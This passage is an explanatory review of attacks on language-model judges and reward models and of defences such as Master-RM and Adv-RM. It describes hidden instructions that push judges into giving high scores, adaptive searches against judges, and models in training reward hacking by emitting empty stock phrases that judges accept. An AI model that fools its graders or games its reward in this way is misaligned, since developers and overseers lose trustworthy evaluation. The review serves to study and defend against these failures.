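# Can adversarial training or formal verification keep language-model judges robust against adaptive attackers?

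## Language-model judges, how they are attacked, and the open question

A language-model judge is a language model that evaluates answers written by people or other models. Given a task, one or more answers and grading instructions, it returns a score, a preference or a yes-or-no verdict. Judges do work that used to need human graders, such as marking answers, ranking AI systems, screening messages for harmful content and supplying the reward when developers train new models. The writer of the text usually gains from a high score, and both people and models in training have found ways to get high scores that their text does not deserve.

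Researchers have proposed two families of defence. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks, ideally ones just found by searching for weaknesses in its current version. Formal verification means proving that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. It is an open question whether either can protect a judge from attackers who know the defence and keep trying to defeat it.

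### What judges do

In their review of the security literature, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judge as a function:

$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$$

$X_n$ is the set of $n$ texts being judged, $C$ is the context (instructions, criteria, sometimes worked examples), $\theta$ is the model's weights and $R$ is the result. With $n = 1$ the judge gives an absolute score, with $n = 2$ it picks the better text, and with more it ranks them. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the judge as taking the text and its context as one combined input. This matters for security because a sentence inside an answer can act on the judge much as a sentence in its instructions does.

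Scores commonly run from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. Comparisons of two answers tend to agree with human opinion better than scores do, according to work that Gu and colleagues survey. Both methods are appealing because expert graders are slow and expensive, and the older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, miss most of what makes a story or a set of instructions good.

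Language-model judges rank chatbots on public benchmarks such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. They are also used in academic peer review. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which more than half of researchers said they use AI tools while reviewing, and press reports of authors hiding instructions to the reviewing model in their manuscripts. In reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and reward, a judge evaluates answers that no simple rule can check. A judge that outputs a number for this purpose is called a reward model.

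### The attacker who writes the answer

The attacker who matters most here controls only the text being judged. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) call this a content-author attack in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. The attacker can write anything in the submitted answer but cannot change the judge's instructions or weights, intercept data on its way to the judge, or see a rival's answer. Encryption and digital signatures give no protection because the hostile text is part of a genuine submission from an authorised person. Such attacks can occur in exam answers, program code with comments and entries to a model leaderboard.

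Write $J_\theta(x, y)$ for the score that the judge gives answer $y$ to task $x$, and $q(x, y)$ for the answer's true quality. The content-author attacker looks for

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y} \; J_\theta(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q(x, y) \le q_{\text{low}}$$

where $q_{\text{low}}$ is a level that an honest grader would fail. In a comparison, the aim becomes a verdict for $y$ over a better answer. The constraint is what separates an attack from an improvement: an answer that scores higher because it is better has attacked nothing.

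Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, compare this attacker, who writes the content being judged, with one who can alter the judge's instructions. Averaged over judges and tasks, their strongest method succeeded in 53.2% of attempts by the content author and 68.5% of attempts by the attacker with access to the instructions. Locking down the instructions is clearly worth doing, but more than half of the content author's attempts still succeed.

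The attack success rate is the share of attempts that change the verdict or score in the attacker's favour. Its meaning depends on what the attacker knows and on the attack budget, which is the queries, edits, computing power or hours the attacker may spend. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes method to defeat it. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) grades the attacker's knowledge in steps, from someone who sees only the final decision, through someone who has read the judge's questions in public documentation, to someone who buys access to the same judge and practises on it in private. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) used a budget of 25 rounds of changes to style alone, keeping the best score so far after each round. That was enough to raise the scores from five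 judges, including scores on questions with objectively right answers. A search that fails after 25 rounds may succeed after 2,500, so a success rate without a budget is hard to interpret. When a judge also decides whether the attack worked, its errors can distort the success rate, a problem that *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines.

### When the attacker is a model in training

No person has to intend an attack. A model that trains against a judge's score will drift towards whatever the judge rewards, and reward hacking is the name for a model learning to raise its reward without doing the task better. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)* splits the judge's score into parts:

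$$J(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

The first part is the reward the answer deserves, $B$ is the sum of the judge's biases (towards length or flattery, for example) and $\epsilon$ is noise. Reward hacking occurs when the average of $B$ rises during training, so that the optimisation exploits the bias instead of improving the true reward. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle (2026)* describes a simple case in which an automatic optimiser rewrote another model's instructions to raise the scores a judge gave its explanations. The optimiser settled on starting every explanation with a stock preamble full of words the judge favoured, which raised the score without improving the explanations.

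Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit first. They trained a small model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to the same question against one another, and used the judge's verdict as the only reward. Their judges had a measurable false positive rate, the share of worthless or wrong answers that a judge accepts, for each of 14 kinds of empty or degenerate answer. They predicted the outcome from a single product:

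$$\text{exposure} = \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is how often the model produces that kind of answer before training starts. If the model never produces an answer that triggers a flaw, the flaw earns no reward, however often the judge would accept such an answer. Exploitation began in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the first kind of answer to be exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It also had the highest false positive rate in only 6 of them.

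Their comparison of two related judges casts doubt on relying on static tests. One judge was a fine-tuned version of the other and was more accurate (0.979 against 0.933). On hard questions, the model in training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in a single run. However, degenerate answers were so rare in the untouched model (19 in 174,760) that Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in an earlier training stage. In control runs without planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The experiments therefore show which loophole becomes dominant once a model already has some tendency to use it, but not how often ordinary training runs go wrong.

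### The two defences as formulas

Adversarial training changes the weights so that the worst attack does as little damage as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y, v)} \left[ \max_{a \in A_B} \; \ell\big(J_\theta(x, a(y)),\, v\big) \right]$$

The expectation is over training examples, each consisting of a task $x$, an answer $y$ and the correct verdict $v$. The set $A_B$ contains the attacks that fit within budget $B$ and leave the correct verdict unchanged. The answer after the attack is $a(y)$, and the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the judge is about it. The attacker chooses an attack to maximize the loss (the inner maximum), and the developer trains the judge to minimize it (the outer minimum).

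Nobody can compute that inner maximum for text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces allows $10^{100}$ strings of only twenty pieces. A developer runs a search instead, which may miss the worst attack. Training therefore reduces an underestimate of the true worst case. The gap may be small or large, and a later attacker with a better search may find attacks that the developer's search missed.

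Formal verification makes a statement about every input in a set:

$$\forall z \in S: \;\; \varphi\big(z, J_\theta(x, z)\big)$$

$S$ is the set of inputs and $\varphi$ is the specification, the exact property to be proved. For example, $S$ might contain every text that differs from a given wrong answer by at most three words, and $\varphi$ might require the judge to reject them all. A certificate is such a guarantee for a single input, showing that no permitted change to it alters the verdict. If the proof is correct, no search over $S$ can find a violation of $\varphi$, regardless of the attacker's budget or skill.

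An attacker can still defeat a verified judge by writing an input outside $S$ or by exploiting a difference between $\varphi$ and what people wanted. Language-model judges give attackers many opportunities to do both. Ideally $S$ would contain all bad answers, but the true quality $q$ of an essay or a piece of advice has no mathematical definition. If it had one, there would be little need for a language-model judge. An adversarially trained judge can fail even on the kinds of attack it was trained against, because the search missed some. Verification rules out violations of $\varphi$ within $S$, but $S$ may include only a small part of what an attacker can write.

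### Durable for how long, and with whose help?

Durable robustness means attack success that stays below a stated limit, at a stated budget, as attackers learn and new attacks appear. The phrase covers two different claims. Let $\text{ASR}_t(\theta, B)$ be the success rate that the best attackers known at time $t$ reach against a judge with weights $\theta$, and let $\alpha$ be the limit. For a judge that its developer leaves unchanged after release, the claim is

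$$\text{ASR}_t(\theta_0, B) \le \alpha \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

For a judge that its developer keeps retraining, the weights carry a date as well:

$$\text{ASR}_t(\theta_t, B) \le \alpha \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

The developer of a maintained judge can retrain it against each new attack, which seems to make this the easier case. The inequality must still hold between the appearance of an attack and the next retraining, and the judge must still treat honest answers properly after each round. Someone must also notice the attack and pay for the work.

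Evidence for one claim does not carry over to the other. A proof suits the unchanged judge because it holds only while the weights stay the same, and each retraining requires a new one. Adversarial training suits the maintained judge better because a developer can repeat it. A single repair may achieve little, however. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues imitated a patch with a rule that blocked one kind of degenerate answer, and in all four the model went on to exploit another.

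### The study that posed the question

In tests published in April 2025, Maloyan and Namiot attacked five judges: two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The four tasks were predicting human preferences, judging answers to search queries, comparing chatbots on MT-Bench and reviewing code. Each combination of judge, task and attack used 50 prompts. An attack counted as a success if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict in a comparison.

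Three of the attack types followed fixed patterns, some of them taken from a public contest in which entrants wrote essays to make judges disagree. The fourth was adaptive. A genetic algorithm altered the attack text, kept the variants that worked best on the judge and repeated the process. It succeeded in 73.8% of attempts against the smaller Gemma model, 72.3% against the larger, 58.2% against Llama, 45.7% against GPT-4 and 42.9% against Claude 3 Opus. Attacks succeeded less often when the task was code review (51.8%) than when it was predicting human preferences (68.7%). Filters helped somewhat, but 42.1% of the adaptive attacks still passed undetected when a check for statistically odd text, a filter for known phrases and a separate classifier were used together.

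These figures are rough. A standard 95% interval for 200 yes-or-no trials at such rates is six or seven points either way, but the paper reports four or five. On Llama, the adaptive search also did slightly worse than the crudest fixed attack, which reached 60.1%. A search that can try any attack should do at least as well as the simplest one, so this search probably stopped well short of the worst case, and the judges were, if anything, more vulnerable than the figures suggest.

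The study tested neither adversarial training nor formal verification. Maloyan and Namiot wrote that both "warrant further investigation". They also wrote that how long any defence lasts against attackers who adapt is an open question, and that answering it requires testing the same defences repeatedly over time.

### Do committees help?

The best defence they tested was a committee of judges that vote. The adaptive attack succeeded in 26.8% of attempts against a committee of five mixed models and 19.3% against a committee of seven. (The paper lists only five judge models, so the committee of seven must have repeated some or included others.) Against single judges, the attack succeeded in 73.8% of attempts on the weakest and 42.9% on the strongest, so the committee of seven improves on the strongest judge by about 24 points.

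Voting alone cannot easily explain the improvement. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the usual argument for committees, a majority is right more often than any single voter if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, and its accuracy rises as the group grows. When voters are wrong more than half the time, a majority does worse than a single voter, and larger groups do worse still. The adaptive attack fooled the five judges 58.6% of the time on average, and a simple majority of seven independent voters at that rate would be fooled about 68% of the time. In his later doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), Maloyan accepts that the smaller Gemma model does not meet the theorem's condition and credits the gain to the variety of the members.

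A more likely explanation is that a text tuned to one judge often fails on another. Attacks that the search developed on the open models worked on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus only 35.2% of the time. If this explains the protection, it depends on the attacker developing attacks on models other than the committee. An attacker who can query the committee itself and search against its combined verdict doesn't have that limitation.

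How much room that attacker would have depends on how often the members go wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, with no attacker present. The items were short reasoning problems, each with labels from 100 people. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of effectively independent votes is

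$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\,\bar\phi}$$

On the main dataset, $\bar\phi$ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The whole panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%. An adversary has good reason to look for these shared mistakes. Committees make attacks harder, and the 19.3% result is good evidence of that for one search at one budget, but it should not be treated as an upper bound.

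### RobustJudge, the baseline for defences that leave the weights alone

The broadest comparison of existing defences is RobustJudge, the test framework that Li, Xu and colleagues built. It covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 judge models. Eight of the attacks follow fixed templates and seven use some form of search. For each task the researchers generated a poor answer, checked by hand that it was poor, attacked the judge with it and measured the effect. To avoid counting genuine improvement as manipulation they subtracted any change in quality from the change in score:

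$$\text{iSDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\, 0.1\,(s'_i - s_i) - (q'_i - q_i) \Big]$$

Here $s_i$ and $s'_i$ are the judge's scores out of ten before and after the attack, and $q_i$ and $q'_i$ are separate measurements of quality on a scale from 0 to 1. When the judge scores a single answer, any positive value counts as a success. This threshold is much lower than the two points Maloyan and Namiot required, which partly explains why the success rates are so high. The strongest attack, a combination of several templates, succeeded 94.55% of the time on translation. In comparisons, where success meant that the judge preferred the bad answer to the reference, it succeeded 51.06% of the time.

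All eight defences leave the judge's weights unchanged. Three try to detect and block attacks, and the other five change the prompt or the way the text enters the model. The table gives the results of Li, Xu and colleagues on translation, where attacks succeeded about 60% of the time against most of the undefended baselines.

| Defence | Attack success left | Ordinary judging kept | Combined risk |
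|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 27.7% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| The same filter, passage by passage | 21.7% | 40.0% | 40.8% |
| A second language model as detector | 27.3% | 66.7% | 30.3% |
| Splitting the text into different word-pieces | 16.8% | 29.7% | 43.6% |
| Markers around the answer | 61.1% | 93.4% | 33.9% |
| Instructions repeated after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% | 35.8% |
| A warning in the instructions | 61.8% | 93.0% | 34.4% |
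| Separate format for instructions and answer | 59.8% | 84.1% | 37.9% |

No defence is best on robustness, ordinary accuracy and computation together. The one that stops most attacks also ruins most honest judging. The detector has the lowest combined risk but needs an extra model call for every answer. The combined risk figure may mislead because it weighs remaining attacks and lost accuracy equally, and it ranks markers around the answer second even though they stopped no attacks. Results also vary widely across the six translation directions. The detector, for example, accepted 66.7% of honest inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

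The wording of the judge's instructions mattered as much as most of the defences. Under one attack, Mistral-7B's failure rate in comparisons was 37.5% with one common template, 96.25% with another, and 14.17% with a template that the researchers had optimised against that same attack. Improvements of this kind require almost no extra resources. However, Li, Xu and colleagues left attackers who know the defence for future work, so their results don't show whether the improvements would hold up against an attacker who has read the new template. Their trial of a commercial judge on Alibaba's cloud platform suggests why this gap matters. Standard attacks barely changed its scores, and a search guided by the returned scores did no better until the researchers combined it with irrelevant padding, after which a flawed answer scored about 8 out of 10. This was a single answer, so it doesn't show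 how often this attack would succeed, but the judge would have passed a static test that used only the standard attacks.

### Old models and new ones

Most of the judges in these two studies are now old. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024, and many of the models in RobustJudge are 7- or 8-billion-parameter models from the same period. Its newest models, GPT-5 and the open model gpt-oss-120B, are from August 2025 and showed no general advantage. Attacks raised the scores GPT-5 gave in 82.8% of cases, though only slightly (an average iSDR of 0.118, or roughly one point in ten). gpt-oss-120B did worse on both measures, at 92.1% and 0.256.

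Results for models from 2026 are more mixed. Li, Xiong and colleagues had 12 models review 898 conference papers, with and without one hidden instruction. Among papers that had scored below 8 out of 10, the instruction raised GPT-5.4's rating in 9.5% of cases and lifted the paper to 8 or above in 1.8%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 65.9% and 56.3%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026, gave higher ratings to between 74% and 79% of such papers, depending on the conference, so a recent release date evidently does not protect a model by itself. The test was also static, and just moving the same instruction to another place in the paper raised the success rate on Gemini 3 Flash from 73% to 91%.

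The study closest to an adaptive test on current models is by Li, Huang and colleagues, who in October 2026 compared safety judges, which decide whether to block a message or an email. Direct commands to the judge and simple excuses, the main attacks in earlier studies, overturned no more than 6% of any general-purpose model's blocks on harmful requests. For some of these models, that is within the range of chance, because the models changed 4% to 9% of their verdicts when given the same clean input again. The adaptive search did better, succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 11 of 50 harmful requests and, in the phishing task, on 13 to 20 of 50 emails. Against Jev, a specialised judge that returns probabilities instead of text, it succeeded on 5 of 50 requests and 6 to 7 of 50 emails.

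These rates are lower than the 45.7% for GPT-4 in 2025, but the tasks, searches and definitions of success all differ, so the comparison can't establish a trend. Still, a judge that stops nearly all the familiar attacks on harmful requests can fail when the attacker is allowed to search. GPT-6 Astra failed in 22% to 40% of cases, depending on the task, and Jev in 10% to 14%. Li, Huang and colleagues ran every system in its default configuration and left hardening to later work, so these figures also describe judges that had not been retrained against the attack.

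## Master-RM, a judge trained to reject empty answers

The defences described so far leave the judge's weights unchanged. Master-RM is an early attempt to change them in the simplest way, by fine-tuning a judge on a fixed set of empty answers labelled as wrong. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) built it after a judge ruined one of their training runs.

### The run that collapsed

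Zhao and colleagues were training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 30,000 questions. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model of the same family about ten times the size. For each question $q$ it received the model's answer $o$ and a correct reference answer $a^*$, and it returned one word:

$$J(q, a^*, o) \in \{\text{YES}, \text{NO}\}$$

A YES earned a reward of 1 and a NO earned 0. The judge's task looks easy, because it is given the right answer and only needs to compare the response with it.

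During training, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the model drifted far from its starting point. Zhao and colleagues then gave it 5,000 new questions. For 94.26% of them, its whole answer was the same stock phrase announcing that reasoning would follow. Nearly all the other answers were one of twelve similar openers. The judge marked about 90% of these answers as correct.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant degenerate answers before a model would exploit them, but here the exploit appeared without planting. Their exposure formula suggests two reasons. The model was probably already producing this kind of phrase often, because ordinary solutions often begin with one, and the judge accepted it on most questions. A single run can't show how common such collapses are.

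### False positive rates on five benchmarks

To test whether other judges had the same fault, Zhao and colleagues wrote ten answers with no content. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were phrases that introduce a solution, in four languages. They submitted each as the complete answer to every question in five benchmarks. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover general knowledge and reasoning, while GSM8K, MATH and AIME cover mathematics, in order of increasing difficulty. None of these answers can be right, so every YES is a false positive. The table gives the average false positive rate over the ten answers, and the last column gives the highest rate for any single answer on any benchmark.

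| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 83.0% | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
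| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6% | 16.1% | 8.5% | 23.4% | 3.7% | 54.1% |
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 6.1% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 87.0% |

The last two are specialised judges trained to compare answers with a reference. They did better than the large open models on average, but each accepted at least one empty answer more than half the time on some benchmark. The averages also obscure failures by the commercial models on particular benchmarks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everything on the general questions but accepted a blank answer to 57.7% of the MATH questions.

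Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five attempts did not reliably help. This lowered the overall average for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

All these judges date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, but at least one newer model has the same fault. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) examined a reward model that judged about 95% of regular responses correctly but accepted 15.1% of responses that had no final answer. Adding a rule-based check lowered this to 11.5%.

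### The repair, step by step

Master-RM's training data started from a published set of 160,000 examples. Each has a question, a reference answer, an answer written by Qwen2.5-7B and a verdict from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The latter model had rewarded empty answers in the collapsed run, but its verdicts on ordinary answers agree well with people's, so this is less of a problem than it might seem.

Zhao and colleagues then made the negative examples:

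1. They drew 20,000 questions at random from the 160,000.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, wrote a step-by-step solution to each.
3. They kept only the first sentence of each solution. It typically restates the task, for instance by announcing that one must find the median of some donations, and gets no further.
4. They labelled all 20,000 sentences NO.
5. They checked that none of the ten test answers appeared in the training data.

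The combined 180,000 examples served for one pass of supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights so that the model gives the labelled verdict a higher probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(q,\,o,\,a^*,\,y)\,\in\,D_{\text{orig}}\,\cup\,D_{\text{neg}}} \log P_\theta(y \mid q, o, a^*)$$

Here $y$ is the verdict, $D_{\text{orig}}$ is the original set and $D_{\text{neg}}$ holds the truncated answers. Unlike the formula for adversarial training, this one has no inner search for the worst attack. The developer picks the attacks once, before training starts, whereas a method such as Adv-RM searches for new ones as the judge changes. The repair therefore needs little compute. Zhao and colleagues applied it to the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct to produce Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B.

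A judge can also be trained to give empty answers a separate label instead of marking them wrong. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, trained a judge with a third label, "invalid", for answers that break off, repeat themselves or refuse the task. They consider such answers especially open to reward hacking, and they found that general models such as GPT-4o were much worse at recognising them than at recognising plainly right or wrong answers.

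### What the negative examples added

On average, Master-RM-7B accepted 0.1% of the empty answers and Master-RM-32B accepted 0.8%. Both models rejected all of them on GSM8K, MATH and AIME. Zhao and colleagues call the rates near zero, which is fair for the 7B model but less so for the 32B model on NaturalReasoning, where its acceptance rate was between 1.3% and 5.4% for nine of the ten empty answers.

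An average of a few per cent can still matter in training. The benchmark has 5,000 questions, so 5.4% is about 270 of them. The judge ran without random sampling, so the same empty answer earns full marks on those questions every time. If the model in training can hardly ever solve one of those questions, the empty answer is its best option, and reinforcement learning would favour it.

Comparing Master-RM-7B with an earlier judge, Multi-sub RM, is a better test of the method. A team that included three of the Master-RM authors trained Multi-sub RM from the same base model on the same 160,000 examples, but without the 20,000 negatives.

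| Judge | Empty answers accepted, all benchmarks | On NaturalReasoning | Worst case | Agreement with people ($\kappa$) | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, not fine-tuned | 12.6% | 15.2% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 5.2% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 84.4% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 0.87 | 86.8% |

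Most of the improvement came before negative examples were added. Acceptance of empty answers fell from 12.6% to 1.1% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the negatives account for at most the last percentage point. The 12.6% was measured with different instructions to the judge, so training may not explain the whole fall. The negatives helped where Multi-sub RM was weak. On NaturalReasoning, they cut its acceptance of a blank answer from 11.5% to 0.1% and of a lone punctuation mark from 11.0% to 2.9%. The training negatives were full sentences, so their effect extended to answers that look quite different.

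The extra rejections did not make the judge noticeably too strict. Five of the paper's authors marked 500 ordinary answers by hand, without help from language models, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Agreement with them is expressed as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Master-RM-7B reached 0.90, the same as GPT-4o. With 500 answers, the gaps between 0.87, 0.90 and 0.91 are too small to rank the fine-tuned judges. On VerifyBench-Hard, a public test of difficult verdicts with human labels, both versions of Master-RM did better than Multi-sub RM.

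However, a judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers is very weak evidence of robustness. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in the collapsed run, had a kappa of 0.88 with the same human markers but accepted two thirds of the empty answers, a weakness that a developer choosing a judge by its agreement with people would have missed.

### New phrases and an outside test

The ten test answers were absent from training, so Master-RM learned something more general than a list of forbidden phrases. But the researchers already knew about these answers when they designed the repair, and all ten were short and empty. The paper's appendix describes an automated search of 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to the known ones. Six of the phrases it found fooled GPT-4o at average rates from 5.4% on AIME to 26.3% on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues tested them only on GPT-4o, so how Master-RM would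 have handled them is unknown.

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) later tested the released 7B model independently. They first ran a search against six general-purpose models for short strings that a language model might readily produce and that turn a judge's NO into a YES. They then tried the resulting strings on Master-RM and counted a question as a failure if any string in the pool, which could hold several hundred, changed the verdict.

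By that measure, Master-RM failed on 2.3% of AIME and Multi-subject questions, 8.9% of GSM8K and 9.6% of MATH. Tested the same way against the original ten phrases, it failed on 0.02% of Multi-subject questions and none in the other three sets. Multi-sub RM did about as well against the new strings, with failure rates of 2.3% to 10.8%. So the 20,000 negatives protected well against the original phrases and close relatives but added almost no protection against strings from an independent search. Two judges are too few to show whether training on one kind of attack ever protects against others.

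The test replaced the whole answer with a string, which was harder on the judges than adding the string to a wrong answer. When Li, Wu and Liu appended the strings to a written-out wrong solution, neither judge accepted any. But the test was mild in that nobody searched for strings that fool Master-RM specifically. An adaptive attacker would do that, and would probably find more.

Results from different laboratories are also hard to combine. The two teams agree on Master-RM, but for General-Verifier, Zhao and colleagues measured rates of up to 87.0% with the ten phrases, while Li, Wu and Liu measured almost zero, probably because they prompted the judge or read its verdict differently.

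### Does the repair survive training?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers can safely use Master-RM as the judge in reinforcement learning, but they report no training run that used it this way. Gupta and Joshi (2026) make the same objection in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, writing that the repair "has been tested only offline". They found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

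One of the seven is by Li, Wu and Liu, who fine-tuned a different judge, Qwen3-30B, on a fixed set of their own strings along with realistic wrong answers. They then trained a half-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems, ten times with the original judge and ten times with the fine-tuned one. With the original judge, five of the ten runs collapsed into producing false positives, and the average run had 655. With the fine-tuned judge, none collapsed and the average was 42. Most of the false positives under the original judge were empty outputs, which the model had found on its own, and fine-tuning the judge removed nearly all of these too. In two of the ten runs with the fine-tuned judge, the answers still shrank to under 30 words.

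This result is encouraging for fixed negatives in general, because the same type of repair held up while a model was learning to raise its reward. However, the model was tiny and the runs lasted only 500 steps. The same experiments also show that a low offline acceptance rate does not guarantee that a judge will hold up in training. General-Verifier accepted fewer than 4% of questions under the pooled strings on every benchmark, the best result of the ten judges, yet training collapsed in all five runs that used it as the judge. It made up final answers for solutions that had broken off before reaching one, and then approved them.

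### Are larger judges safer?

One alternative to retraining a judge is to use a bigger one, which helps on ordinary answers. The accuracy of Liu and colleagues' CompassVerifier rose from 85.0% with 3 billion parameters to 90.8% with 32 billion. On empty answers, Zhao and colleagues found no steady improvement with size across seven Qwen2.5 models. The 0.5B model accepted the fewest, but its kappa with people was 0.10, so its verdicts were nearly useless. Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5B and 3B, fell at 7B and 14B, and rose again at 32B and 72B. The 7B model accepted 12.6% overall and the 72B model 66.8%. The two Llama models accepted similar shares, 76.9% for 8B and 80.6% for 70B, so the rise may be particular to Qwen2.5. Even after training to reject empty answers, the 32B Master-RM accepted more of them than the 7B one.

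Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge solves the question itself, finds that its own result matches the reference, and outputs YES without properly reading the submitted answer. They tested this by deleting the question from the judge's input. As the explanation predicts, the 72B model's false positive rate dropped from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must also cause false positives there. Deleting the question is an easy fix for mathematics, but for many general questions the judge needs to see the question to grade the answer fairly.

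Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) observed the opposite in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (also known as RLSR), where the judges had no reference answer. When Qwen2.5-7B judged arithmetic puzzles, the model in training learned to exploit all but the most explicit of four versions of the judge's instructions. They found GPT-4o, judging integration problems, more resistant to reward hacking and less sensitive to wording, and the trained model's score rose from 50% to 67%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose sharply, but scores from a panel of reference judges improved much less. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel 92% of the time, the two scores stayed close together.

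These findings conflict less than they appear to. Neither of the last two studies varied size alone. The judges came from different families or had different training, OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o, and Simonds and colleagues also changed the task and the model being trained. The studies compared something closer to general competence, and a more competent judge makes fewer of the ordinary mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. Zhao and colleagues measured one specific fault, which can be severe even in a competent judge. Their 72B judge agreed more closely with people than the 7B one did (0.88 against 0.80) but accepted five times as many empty answers. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that larger judges are not reliably safer, and a developer who switches to a larger one still has to test it on empty answers.

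## Adv-RM, a reward model trained against a learned attacker

Adv-RM replaces Master-RM's fixed negative examples with an attacker, a second language model trained by reinforcement learning to write bad answers that the reward model scores highly. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues at NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology presented the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025). Adv-RM comes close to the full formula for adversarial training because it restarts the search for attacks whenever the reward model changes.

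### What the attacker learns to write

An ordinary reward model learns from pairs of answers. For each prompt $x$, annotators have preferred one answer, $y_w$, to another, $y_\ell$, and training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_\ell)} \Big[ \log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x, y_w) - R_\theta(x, y_\ell)\big) \Big]$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. The loss does not directly constrain the scores of answers unlike any in the data, so a reward model can give such an answer a high score without training ever correcting it.

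The attacker starts as a copy of an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ideally, its reward would be the target's score minus the answer's true quality, but nobody can compute true quality. Bukharin and colleagues use a second reward model in its place. Let $R_1$ be the score from the target and $R_2$ the score from the second model, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker's reward is

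$$R_{\text{adv}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x, y) - \lambda R_2(x, y) & \text{if } R_1(x, y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x, y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the chat model's own answers to the prompt, and $C$ is a large constant that discourages answers that score below the threshold.

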